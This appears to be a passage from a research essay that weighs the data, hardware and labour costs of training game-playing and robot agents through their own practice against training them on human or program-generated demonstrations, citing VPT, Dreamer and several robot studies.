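About 320 of the agent's 1,000 attempts succeeded. Even if each success had been as useful for training as a demonstration, together they would have added only about three points, about the same as the margin of error. In the larger test, about 6,000 successes should have added nearly six points, yet there was no clear gain. The agent therefore probably learned less from its successes than it would have from as many demonstrations. Its movements varied less than the demonstrator's, so it may have learned little from copying them.

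### When further demonstrations stop paying

The two robot experiments may have produced different results because they tested agents at different stages. In the block-pushing task, more demonstrations had almost no effect on the real robots, so practice needed only a small gain to do better. In the chess task, demonstrations were still helping. By the estimate above, another 1,000 would add about eight points to an agent that had 1,000, but only one point to an agent that had 10,000. A practice method that reliably added three points would therefore be better than another 1,000 demonstrations only for the second agent.

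Comparing practice with demonstrations therefore requires knowing whether more demonstrations have stopped helping, which is easy to get wrong. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) reports that gains levelled off on one robot task, but leaves open whether extra demonstrations had stopped helping or the fixed training length had limited the gains. Kripner and Straka found that gradually reducing the size of the updates at the end of training could improve results by up to 31 points with no new data. If the agent trained on demonstrations is trained carelessly, practice will look better than it is.

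Practice also needs some successes to learn from, and two of VPT's agents had almost none, one with logs and the other with smelting. Practice should be most useful once an agent sometimes succeeds and more demonstrations add little. But the chess agents already succeeded 32% and 60% of the time and still didn't improve, so some success isn't enough. The block-pushing robot practised in many short rounds and got a reward for each step of progress, while the chess agents trained on one large batch of their attempts. This may explain part of the difference in results, but nobody has tested it.

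Demonstrations and a robot's own practice can also have different benefits. *AeroManip-VLA* (2026), a study of flying robots with arms, found that reinforcement learning took much more interaction than imitation but produced shorter and more varied routes. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026), the best training mixture was half expert demonstrations and half the robot's own attempts at familiar tasks. Many of those attempts failed, but they helped the robot keep its earlier abilities and follow instructions in a new setting.

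### What each route costs

The amounts of practice and demonstration data can vary greatly among Minecraft agents. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that Dreamer 3, the predecessor of Dreamer 4, found diamonds with no human data. The agent had a hand-designed reward and simplified controls, and needed about 1,400 hours of play.

| Agent | Human play | Agent's own play |
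|---|---|---|
| VPT | 1,962 hours with keys, about 70,000 hours of web video | About 200,000 hours |
| Dreamer 3 | None | About 1,400 hours |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 hours | None in the real game |
| Ryu and colleagues' agent | 2,946 hours of video for the planner | 140 hours |
| Player-1 | 16.4 hours | At most about 140 hours, in small games |

These agents have different aims, so the table doesn't show which is most efficient. Its practice times range from far less than the human play time to several times more. Agents that rely on demonstrations also need many hours of them, such as 40,000 for *NitroGen* and more than 10,000 for Lumine 2.

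An hour of human play costs more than an hour of practice. Baker and colleagues put the paid play they really needed at about $2,000, and estimated that recording tens of thousands of hours this way would have cost millions. Ignoring the cost of setting up the practice, it is cheaper than demonstrations if:

hours of practice needed ÷ hours of human play saved < cost of an hour of human play ÷ cost of an hour of practice

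If recording and labelling an hour of human play costs $30, and running the game and the models for an hour costs $3, practice is cheaper as long as it takes fewer than ten hours to replace one hour of human play. At these prices, VPT's 200,000 hours of practice would cost $600,000, as much as 20,000 hours of human play. The same calculation for SIMA 2 requires knowing how long it practised.

Both routes also require computing power for training. VPT's imitation stage alone took 720 graphics processors about nine days, and Dreamer 4 trained on between 256 and 1,024 of Google's own AI chips. Training may also weaken an agent's general abilities. GameScaling-9B, which learned from recordings without reinforcement learning, lost about 45 percentage points on text-based tests of general ability. Player-1 stayed within one point of its original model after both stages of its training, though it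 also trained on far fewer recordings than most such agents.

Practice is also easier in games because a program can reset them, whereas a person has to reset a real scene, as Dong and colleagues point out. One person could watch all three or four block-pushing robots for the roughly 20 hours of each experiment, stepping in when a block fell off the table, whereas recording demonstrations takes one person per robot. The robots at Physical Intelligence needed people to reset the scene, judge the attempts and make corrections. In a single-player game, loading a saved state removes most of this work. An online multiplayer game is less convenient, because an agent can't reload it and its mistakes spoil other people's play.

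Demonstrations probably take less effort than practice when an agent hardly ever succeeds and a person can show it what to do in a few minutes, such as which key puts out the campfire in ASKA. They are also safer when a failure does damage or takes a long time to undo. Practice is better when an agent succeeds now and then, attempts are short and the result is easy to check. A new game will usually contain both kinds of task, so one person could record the few things the agent never manages and leave it to practise the rest.

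Programs can also produce demonstrations. In *DATAFARM* (2026), a robot succeeded 56.7% of the time after learning from a planning program's demonstrations, compared with 61.7% after human demonstrations. In *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026), an AI coding agent writes a game and a script that plays it well, and a model learns to imitate the script. Kripner and Straka found that simulated demonstrations can also help a real robot arm. With 128 human demonstrations, the arm moved the king successfully in 18 of 25 trials if it had trained on simulated ones first, and in 2 of 25 if it hadn't. Producing demonstrations this way is inexpensive wherever a program can read the exact state of the world. ASKA doesn't allow that, so the choice there is still between paying people to play and letting the agent learn from its own attempts.
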